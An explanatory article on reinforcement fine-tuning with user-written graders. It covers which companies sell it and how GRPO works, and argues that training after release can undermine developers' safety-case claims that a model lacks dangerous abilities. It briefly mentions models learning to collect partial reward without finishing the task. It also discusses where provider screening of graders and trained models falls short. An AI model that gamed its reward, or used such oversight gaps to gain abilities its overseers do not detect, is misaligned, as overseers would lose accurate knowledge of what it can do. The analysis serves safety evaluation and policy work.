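# Reinforcement fine-tuning with user-supplied graders as a source of capability gains after release

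## What reinforcement fine-tuning is and why it bears on claims of inability

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a finished language model by having a grader score the model's attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. The person who orders the training supplies the grader, which is a program, a second model or a formula that turns an attempt into a number. That person does not have to show the model how to do the task, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the older and more familiar method, requires example answers that the model learns to reproduce. Companies have sold both methods as services, and researchers have published recipes for running them on models that anyone can download.

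Developers usually measure a model's abilities before release. Customers can later improve some of those abilities by fine-tuning the model, and the developer's measurements then understate what it can do. For most tasks, this improvement is the purpose of offering fine-tuning. It becomes a safety question when the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, and the developer justified the release on the grounds that the model lacked it.

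### The same task under each method

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a law firm wants a model that reads a contract clause and names its category. *CUAD* (2021), a public dataset for training models to do some of the work of contract review, uses 41 categories of clause that lawyers pay particular attention to, including governing law, exclusivity and revenue sharing. Lawyers labeled 13,101 clauses in 510 contracts for the dataset, according to *MExAS* (2026), which reuses the data to test search by AI agents.

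Under SFT, the firm uploads a file of prompts, each with the response it wants. One entry might pair the text of a clause with the response "Governing Law". OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten such pairs and recommends starting with 50 well-crafted ones. Training then makes the model more likely to produce those responses. If the firm also wants the model to reason through a clause in a particular way before answering, a person or another model has to write out that reasoning.

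Under RFT, the firm uploads prompts and a grader. OpenAI's guide to its RFT service describes a data file in which each line holds a prompt and any extra fields the grader needs. Here the extra field would be the correct category, and the grader could simply compare two strings, giving one point for a match and zero otherwise. The firm does not provide any explanation of how a lawyer recognizes an exclusivity clause. The platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training changes) to favor the responses that scored well, and repeats the process.

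In that guide's worked example, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy, giving a verdict and a short explanation. A string comparison scores the verdict, a second language model scores the explanation between zero and one, and each score counts for half of the total. The law firm could do the same if it wanted reasons as well as labels.

With one-word answers, the two training files look almost alike, since both contain the clause and its label. SFT trains the model to reproduce the label, while RFT uses it only to check whether an attempt was right, so the model may reach it by any reasoning. The contrast is sharper for tasks such as programming, where a customer can supply tests that a program must pass without supplying a program that passes them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe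 SFT as imitating expert behavior and depending heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning as updating a model from its own output.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises customers to pick tasks that a grader can score without human involvement, that have answers careful people agree on, and that the model already solves occasionally. It also warns against tasks that reward lucky guesses. For example, *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests of legal reasoning, turned 38 of the CUAD categories of contract clauses into yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of clauses from inside and outside each category. Random answers would be right half the time. This is fine for a test, because everyone can see the baseline, but it makes a poor training signal, because half of the careless attempts would earn full marks. A firm could greatly reduce this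 problem by asking the model to choose one category out of 41.

### Terms for attempts and scores

The starting model is the model before the customer's training begins, and it usually has some relevant abilities. OpenAI, for example, offered RFT only on its reasoning models, which already work through a problem at length before they answer.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a training task, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools such as a search engine. RFT normally generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt. In the simplest arrangement, which *Rewards as Labels* (2026) describes, each rollout gets a one or a zero, and the scores divide the group into attempts to encourage and attempts to discourage. For example, if three of eight rollouts label a clause correctly, training can encourage those three and discourage the other five, but if all eight are wrong, the scores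 don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute by checking the result. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives examples including unit tests for code, exact matches to the answers to mathematics problems, and checks that an output follows a required format. The string comparison on clause categories is also a verifiable reward. A second model's opinion of an explanation is not, although a customer can still use it as a grader. "Grader" is therefore the broader term, and having a grader does not mean that it is reliable.

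Two measures of success recur in the research. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that this is exactly what the training optimizes when answers are scored right or wrong. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that labels a difficult clause correctly on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10 percent on that clause, but its pass@10 is about 65 percent if the attempts are independent. Pass@k matters to someone who can check answers easily, because they can run the model many times and keep a correct answer, while someone who has to act on the first answer gets only pass@1. Much of the dispute over what RFT does to a model concerns whether it merely raises pass@1 toward the pass@k the model already had.

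### From research recipe to product

Companies used reinforcement learning on language models well before customers could order it. The standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. By April 2024 OpenAI's *Custom Models* program included reinforcement learning for particular domains, but only for selected organizations working directly with OpenAI's researchers. The program was best suited to organizations with billions of tokens (word fragments) of their own data. That November, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, and in *Tülu 3* they called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They acknowledged that others had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. They extended it to tasks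 where a program can check whether the model followed instructions, made it the last stage in training a general-purpose model, and released the data and code.

OpenAI previewed RFT in December 2024 as a research program open to applications from organizations. It recommended RFT for tasks with a "correct" answer in fields such as law, healthcare and finance. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* describes a demonstration in which the model was given a patient's symptoms and asked for the genes most likely to be responsible. The grader compared the model's list with the known answer. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, Nathan Lambert of the Tülu 3 team observed that OpenAI's data format and type of optimizer were the same as his group's, so in a sense open versions existed before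 OpenAI's product. These open recipes are still available, though OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users.

The third event came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the weights of the models it describes. DeepSeek trained the first of them, R1-Zero, without any SFT stage. Simple rules scored whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format, and nothing constrained the reasoning itself. The paper defends this choice by arguing that a model that learns by copying human reasoning has its performance "inherently capped" by the examples people provide. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for the main R1 model DeepSeek began with thousands of example conversations and combined SFT with reinforcement learning. Customers can also combine the two methods, which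 makes them harder to compare.

### What an inability argument claims

Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems do the same. The term "inability argument" comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the arguments a developer might make into four categories. An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause the harm in question in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that, even if the system could cause harm, measures such as monitoring would prevent it. The other two categories rest on the system's good behavior and on the advice of other,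 credible AI systems.

A developer might argue, for instance, that its model is safe to release because it cannot find and exploit software flaws well enough to help a person without technical skills attack a power grid. The evidence would be the model's failure on a set of practice hacking problems. This argument is attractive because the developer need not prove anything about its monitoring or the model's inclinations. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call inability the simplest and best understood argument of its kind. They reported in November 2024 that developers largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out.

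A test measures the model on the day of the test, but the argument has to hold for as long as people use the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore include among their explicit premises that the system will stay incapable even as it learns or as people modify it during that period. They mention the obvious way this premise could fail, which is that anyone can train a model on data that brings out new capabilities once its developer has made the weights public. If the premise is false, the conclusion does not follow, even if the practice hacking problems were well chosen and the scores were accurate.

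How much the premise has to cover depends on who controls the weights. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the models its customers produce, and OpenAI's guide mentions a safety screening before a customer can use a newly trained model. Strictly speaking, a developer that depends on such screening is making a control argument, not an inability argument. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, cannot rely on screening. Goemans and colleagues note that people can copy and redistribute such a model, so the developer cannot effectively take it offline. The developer's argument therefore has to cover any training others may add later.

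One response is to leave a margin. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for additional training using more than a tenth of the computing power of the model's original training. Once users exceed the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. This is sensible, but a margin expressed in computing power is useful only to someone who knows roughly how much ability a given amount of further training adds. There is no reason to assume that SFT and RFT add the same amount.

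The same uncertainty affects tests for hidden abilities, in which evaluators can fine-tune a model on a task and see whether it then succeeds. This is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues called SFT the gold standard for such tests. They reasoned that if a model still fails after training on human demonstrations, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least when using the strategies in the demonstrations. They considered a failed attempt at reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because the method reinforces good behavior when it occurs but does not directly encourage the model to search for it intelligently.

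That point holds for failed runs, but a single customer whose training works is enough to disprove the claim of inability. Goemans and colleagues describe a case in which SFT would mislead evaluators. A model may be unable to learn the task from the demonstrations it receives, yet be able to succeed with a strategy the evaluators did not think of. A grader that scores only the result would reward that strategy if the model happened to find it.

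Whether RFT undermines inability arguments more than SFT already does therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether its gains are larger or less bounded. They are larger if the same model ends up with a higher score on the same task. They are less bounded if training can take the model past anything the customer could have demonstrated, which is plausible where people can check a result they could not have produced. However, OpenAI warns in its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide that a model with a success rate of zero on a task cannot improve at it through RFT, which would limit the gains to tasks the starting model can already do occasionally. The second question is whether developers allow for these gains in their evaluations, either by training the model against a grader before release or by leaving a large enough margin for customers who will do so afterwards.

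## Where customers can get it: commercial services and open recipes

How much control a developer has over later training depends largely on how people access the model. Some customers train a closed model, whose weights are private, on a platform run by the developer or a partner. Others rent a service that trains open-weight models on the provider's hardware. People with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and train it themselves. The table shows who controls each part of the process.

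| | Closed model on the developer's or a partner's platform | Open-weight model on a hosted service | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The provider keeps them | The customer usually owns them | The user has them |
| Grader | The customer writes it and the provider usually runs it | The customer writes it and, on many services, runs it | The user writes and runs it |
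| Training loop | The provider runs it | The provider or the customer's code runs it | The user runs it |
| Use of the result | Through the provider, for as long as it keeps the model available | On the service or elsewhere | Wherever the user likes |

During 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers, which made closed models harder to train. Training open-weight models became easier over the same period, and at least five companies now sell reinforcement learning on them.

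### Closed models

OpenAI's RFT service closed about a year and a half after its preview. In May 2025, five months after the preview, OpenAI opened it to organizations that had verified their identity, and offered it only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The customer supplied the prompts and the grader, and could pause a job to test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. OpenAI ran everything else. After training, the customer could use the new model through OpenAI's API but never received the weights.

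OpenAI then closed its fine-tuning platform in stages. From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. From July 2, organizations could not create fine-tuning jobs unless they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. These dates apply to "self-serve" fine-tuning, so they do not rule out private arrangements like the earlier Custom Models program.

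RFT itself seems to have ended sooner. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its running list of models due for retirement. By mid-November o4-mini was no longer listed among the upcoming shutdowns, so it has almost certainly been shut down. OpenAI's guide offered RFT on no other model, so customers who still have access can probably run only other kinds of fine-tuning job, such as SFT. The models those jobs produce may not last long either. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all fine-tuned versions of these models are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last new jobs.

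In replies to *Deprecation notice* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's email that a user posted on the company's forum, people complained about losing fine-tuned models they had spent a lot of time adjusting. One expected to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. A few forum posts don't show where customers in general will go, but the complaint is accurate, because on a closed platform the gains from training last only as long as the provider keeps the model running. This helps safety, since a provider that discovers a dangerous fine-tuned model can switch it off.

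Microsoft also sells RFT on OpenAI's models through Foundry, its AI development platform. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as available by invitation only. GPT-5 was in preview until late May 2026, when Microsoft's *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) announced "gated" general availability. Customers still need approval, but approved customers receive the support commitments of a finished product. The announcement came about three weeks after OpenAI closed its own platform to newcomers. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to its own API, so they do not show how long Microsoft will keep offering either model.

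Approved customers who train GPT-5 through Microsoft start from an older model. The version available to them dates from August 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove it from its own API on December 11, 2026. OpenAI recommends a model from its GPT-6.1 series as the replacement.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers RFT on one of Amazon's closed models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025), customers of its Bedrock service could at first train only Nova 2 Lite, with other models to follow. AWS aimed the service at "everyday developers" without deep expertise in machine learning. Customers upload prompts and choose a rule-based grader or an AI judge, and AWS automates the rest.

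In June 2026 AWS added a version for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026) describes training a model in the customer's own "agent environment", the software in which the agent acts, and rewarding the full sequence of its decisions. The service supports Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models. Customers have more control than if they supplied only a grader, because they also decide which actions the model can take during training and what results from them.

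### Open-weight models on hosted services

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers control much of the training process without owning the hardware that trains the model. Its API consists mainly of four functions. If the law firm from the earlier example used Tinker to train a model to categorize contract clauses, its program would call `sample` to generate several answers for a clause. The firm's own computer would score each answer by comparing it with the correct category. The program would then send the answers back with numbers based on their scores, and `forward_backward` would work out how to change the weights to favor the better answers. `optim_step` would make the change, and `save_state` would store the result. The firm could repeat this for as many clauses as it liked.

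The same functions support SFT if the firm skips the sampling and sends example answers instead. A platform like OpenAI's sells SFT and RFT as separate products, so it can allow one and refuse the other. On Tinker, the customer's code determines which one is used.

Tinker imposes some technical limits. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference page, a customer typically begins by creating a client for LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. This cheaper form of fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Customers must also choose from the models that the company hosts. Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the company has since added more than 20 others, including models from the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families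 and its own Inkling. They range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Several were available on Tinker the day their developers released them, so a developer that publishes weights cannot count on a delay before hosted training begins.

Thinking Machines Lab dropped the waitlist for Tinker around the end of 2025, writing in *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* that "Everybody can use Tinker now". The same update added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model built for long chains of reasoning and tool use.

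Other companies have adopted a similar division of labor. In Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, customers write their own SFT or reinforcement learning loop for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and own the resulting model. Baseten uses function names nearly identical to Tinker's. Fireworks AI publishes a complete example of training a model on math problems, including the dataset, reward and training loop. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. The example also tests the model before and after training, so customers can see whether the run helped.

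By December 2026 AWS had a service of this kind too, called training sessions. AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* describes three operations with the same names as Tinker's `sample`, `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. The model stays loaded on AWS's processors between calls, while the reward function runs on the customer's machine. Customers can combine SFT and reinforcement learning in one loop, update the whole model or a small part of it, or try a method from a recent paper. It is less clear which models they can use, because the page names only GPT-OSS 20B, followed by what looks like an editor's reminder to confirm the full list.

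AWS also sells a simpler version in which it runs the loop for the customer. In March 2026, it extended this service to 12 more models, including gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in 2025 (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Customers could therefore buy RFT on an OpenAI model from AWS about six weeks before OpenAI closed its own platform to new customers.

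The hosted services differ considerably in the size of the models they offer. AWS's *Model customization* documentation lists 38 models for various kinds of fine-tuning. The largest have 120 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the largest on Tinker. The services generally cannot fine-tune closed models from other companies. AWS's customization agent, for example, can compare a customer's model with Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but it can fine-tune only open-weight models.

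Several services have nearly the same interface, so a customer turned away by one provider could probably move to another with modest code changes. The customer could keep the same grader but would have to find the same model there or accept a different one. One provider's refusal therefore won't necessarily stop a project.

### Training on the user's own machines

Good free software is available for training open-weight models. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing these models, offers TRL, a library with ready-made trainers for SFT, GRPO and other methods. The user gives the GRPO trainer a model, a set of prompts and a reward function written in Python. verl, which began at the Chinese company ByteDance, suits larger runs. It coordinates the software that generates rollouts with the software that updates the weights, and spreads the work over many processors. Google offers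 OpenRL for the same kind of work. A newcomer can begin by repeating the Tülu 3 run, which is known to work.

A user may prefer this route even when hosted services are available. At the start of December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering. AWS advertises SFT on Ergo, using LoRA, but does not list RFT among the options for that model. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can also download Ergo's weights, run the model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. A user can therefore train Ergo against a grader without waiting for AWS to sell the service.

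Customers who run their own training can also rent the machines. On SageMaker's training jobs and dedicated clusters, they choose the hardware and can bring their own software, and AWS lets them run training jobs inside a private network with no internet connection. AWS knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but a customer who brings their own training software doesn't have to tell AWS what the grader rewards. For oversight, this is closer to owning the machines than to using OpenAI's platform.

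Users who download and train Ergo also keep the result, because Amazon cannot recall their copies. OpenAI, by contrast, could retire o4-mini and every fine-tuned version of it on the same day. If a user finds a training method that produces a dangerous ability, the developer may never hear of it.

### What providers check

A company that sells RFT could look for dangerous projects when a customer signs up, when the customer uploads data or a grader, and when training ends. The companies' public documents are most explicit about checks at signup. OpenAI required organizations to verify themselves, and Microsoft requires customers to get approval before training GPT-5. But Thinking Machines Lab invites anyone to sign up for Tinker, and Fireworks AI's instructions start with creating a key in its dashboard or from the command line. Identity checks can discourage misuse and make it easier to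 trace, but they reveal little about what a customer intends to train.

Customers uploaded their prompts and grader to OpenAI's platform, which automatically recorded the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output at each validation step. OpenAI could therefore have seen what a customer was rewarding and how the model responded. The safety screening of the finished model, mentioned earlier, was a further check.

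These records matter because a provider can learn less from the uploaded file under RFT than under SFT. An SFT file contains the answers the model will learn to give, so a provider can search it for harmful material. An RFT file may contain only questions and a test for checking the answers. If someone trained a model to find flaws in software, the file might consist of programs and a check for whether they crash, and a company testing its own products might upload a similar file. To judge the purpose, a provider would have to examine the grader and the rollouts, and perhaps ask the customer.

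According to its guide, Microsoft limits graders written in Python to 256 kilobytes of code, two minutes of running time, one processor core and two gigabytes of memory, and does not let them connect to a network. These limits rule out some tasks, such as those that need a long simulation, but they do not restrict the subject of the training. The libraries available to graders include RDKit, for chemistry, and scikit-bio, for biology, both of which have many legitimate uses. Microsoft is also testing graders that run on a remote server, where the limits would not apply and Microsoft could not see the scoring. The guide does not describe any review of the uploaded data, a grader's purpose or the finished model, though Microsoft may conduct such reviews under its general rules for the platform.

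AWS's description of SageMaker deals mostly with protecting the customer through encryption, control over who can see the data, and records that trace a model back to its training data. AWS includes evaluation for "accuracy, bias, and safety" as a feature customers can use, but it does not describe a test a model must pass before the customer receives the weights.

On Tinker and in AWS's training sessions, the grader can stay on the customer's computer. The provider still generates the rollouts, so it has the prompts and answers, and it receives instructions about which answers to encourage. It could try to detect misuse from those, but it would have to infer the grader's purpose. Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on customers' content, and AWS makes a similar promise about data and trained weights. Either company could keep its promise and still scan the content for misuse.

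A test of the finished model has a different weakness. If it only checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, it may miss an improvement in technical ability. For example, a model that has become better at finding software flaws might refuse every harmful request in the test and still be more useful to an attacker who describes the work as routine security testing. To notice the change, the provider would need to measure that ability before and after training.

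### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone can train open-weight models without oversight, and this matters more now that the best of them are only months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap from benchmark scores. He put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

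The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that open-weight models had roughly reached the level of closed models from spring 2026. This estimate is more relevant to concerns about hacking, since a model can do well on general benchmarks without being equally good at breaking into computer systems.

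Both estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed models available, but few customers can train those closed models. The GPT-5 version that Microsoft offers by invitation is 16 months old, and by either estimate the best open-weight models have passed the level closed models had reached when it came out. Customers who want the strongest starting model for RFT will therefore probably do better with an open-weight one, which also comes with fewer restrictions.

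This advantage is smaller for someone who can only afford to train a small model, because the estimates describe the best open-weight models, which tend to be very large. The lag is also an average, so it may be longer or shorter for a particular task. Even so, a developer that keeps its weights private and refuses to sell RFT cannot assume this will keep an ability out of reach for long. If the current gaps persist, people will be able to download a model of similar general ability within about three months, or of similar hacking ability within about half a year, and train it against any grader they choose.

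## How graded samples change a model

Training a model against a grader means repeating a short loop hundreds or thousands of times. The best-documented version is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems and later used for R1. Commercial services may use other algorithms, but any algorithm has to turn the grader's scores into changes to the model's weights.

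### One step with eight attempts

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example is training a model to categorize contract clauses. One step goes like this:

1. The training software draws a prompt, here a clause, from the firm's file.
2. The current model answers the prompt eight times. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
3. The grader scores the eight rollouts. Say two name the right category and get 1, and the other six get 0.
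4. The software compares each score with the rest of the group. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. Researchers call these numbers advantages.
5. The software changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens in the correct rollouts become more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely.
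6. The changed model answers the next prompt, and the loop repeats.

In practice, each training step covers many prompts. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and several academic partners, uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts per step.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so an attempt earns credit for being better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt, even if all of them are poor. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless digression, the update makes the digression more likely too. The method relies on averaging over many attempts to cancel this out, since pointless digressions should turn up about as often in wrong answers as in right ones.

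The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the model's score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of memory and makes the method more practical for small teams.

### The objective

Written out, GRPO adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}L_i\right]$$

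where each rollout contributes an average over its tokens,

$$L_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $n_i$ is its length in tokens, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled groups.

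The probability ratio, $\rho_{i,t}$, is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. It starts at one. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so the software often makes several updates from the same batch (16 in DAPO), and these updates move the ratio away from one.

Clipping limits how far the model moves on each batch of rollouts. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once a token in a good rollout is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a token in a bad rollout, it stops rewarding further decreases once the token is 0.8 times as likely. *DAPO* points out that the upper limit restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28. Because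 either limit starts again with each batch, clipping slows change without preventing it. At a factor of 1.2 per batch, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to about 0.95 in 25 batches.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the starting model. $D$ estimates how much the two models' probabilities differ for a token, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04. DAPO drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in math problems, also drops it. A platform could apply the penalty to its customers' training runs, but people who run their own training loop can set $\beta$ to zero, so developers of open-weight models cannot count on it to limit how much the model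 changes.

Researchers also disagree about the two divisions in the formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that both introduce a bias. Dividing by length gives each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens half the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 1,000. This weaker penalty may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its group's scores. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, or 0.433 in the law firm's example and 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, the update is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.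 A group with one success in eight then counts 44 percent as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66 percent under GRPO. The division gives more weight to tasks the model rarely solves, which suits a customer trying to bring out a rare ability. Under either rule, a group whose rollouts all get the same score contributes nothing to the update.

### Why a task the model never solves teaches nothing

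If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero. Apart from any drift penalty, the prompt then has no effect on the weights. This explains OpenAI's warning that RFT cannot improve a model at a task on which its success rate is zero.

For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one right and one wrong answer, is

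$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

assuming the attempts are independent. The table gives this chance for three group sizes. Bay and Yearick describe eight as a common choice, DAPO uses 16, and DeepSeekMath used 64.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
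| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When a model solves a task one time in ten, many groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, which the training software can use. At one time in a thousand, more than 99 percent of groups contain only failures and are wasted. Progress is therefore likely to be slow at first and then speed up, because each success that the training reinforces makes the next mixed group more likely.

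Wasted groups are common in practice. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters attempted 37,970 math problems eight times each before training. It got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4 percent of the problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with roughly 17,000 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. About 39,000 of the approximately 138,000 rollouts were correct, and only about 10,000 prompts produced at least one correct answer.

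*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when a larger share of their problems produced no correct rollout, with a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints. This doesn't show that wasting rollouts on those problems caused the poor results, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

Seeing no successes in a modest number of attempts also does not show that RFT has nothing to build on. If a model fails a task 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which is enough for RFT to work with. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts. After enough ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earned some reward on about 6 percent of them. Some of these problems may have had a small success rate all along, and training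 on the others may have made some newly solvable.

### Getting the first successes

A customer whose model almost never succeeds has several options, and they differ mainly in what the customer has to supply.

**Larger groups** need only more computing power. On a task the model solves once in a thousand attempts, going from eight rollouts to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group from 0.8 to 6 percent and takes eight times the computing power. Eight separate groups of eight have the same 6 percent chance of containing a success, but a larger group gives a steadier estimate of how the model usually performs. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 50 percent success rate needs 11 rollouts to get, on average, 95 percent of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a task with a 5 percent success rate needs 69.

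Partial credit requires a more detailed grader. If none of eight programs passes all ten tests, but one passes seven and the others pass two each, a grader that counts passed tests gives that program a higher score. *DeepSeekMath* goes further and scores each step of the reasoning, which requires a separate model trained to judge steps.

With partial credit, a trivial difference in score or an error in the grader can change the model as much as a real success, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Seven scores of 0 and one of 0.01 produce the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1. The model may also learn to collect partial points without finishing the task. If this happens, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook drawn from training runs on one or a few processors, recommends making the extra points depend on a correct answer. A strict version of that rule would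 remove the credit for near misses, so it makes sense only once the model sometimes succeeds.

**Choosing tasks by difficulty** requires a large and varied set of prompts. DAPO generates more rollouts than it needs and discards groups with uniform scores. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain from any single change. The drawback is that generating the discarded rollouts takes computing power. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which prompts will produce groups with mixed scores, using the model's results before training and updating the prediction during training. It raised accuracy from 37.5 to 42.9 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for prompts chosen at random, and DAPO needed about 2.1 times as many rollouts to match it. These methods save computing power, but as Koyluoglu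 notes, no way of choosing prompts can produce a training signal from a prompt with a success rate of zero.

A more ambitious kind of curriculum uses easier tasks to build skills for the hard ones, but this does not always help. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones. It improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then leveled off below a model trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to training tending to keep improving whatever already earns rewards. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly and an unrelated one slowed learning considerably. They mixed easy and hard problems rather than moving from one to the other, so a well-ordered sequence might do better, though designing one takes knowledge of the task.

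**Supervised examples** must come from a person or another model that can already do the task. The customer runs SFT on worked solutions until the model succeeds occasionally, then switches to RFT. This can take very few examples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested each model up to 256 times per problem and picked 20 problems that it barely solved or just failed to solve. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, ran GRPO on a larger set, and then repeated the process twice. Over the three rounds, the number of training problems that the models could not solve in 256 attempts fell. Researchers disagree about whether such methods add abilities or make rare ones common.

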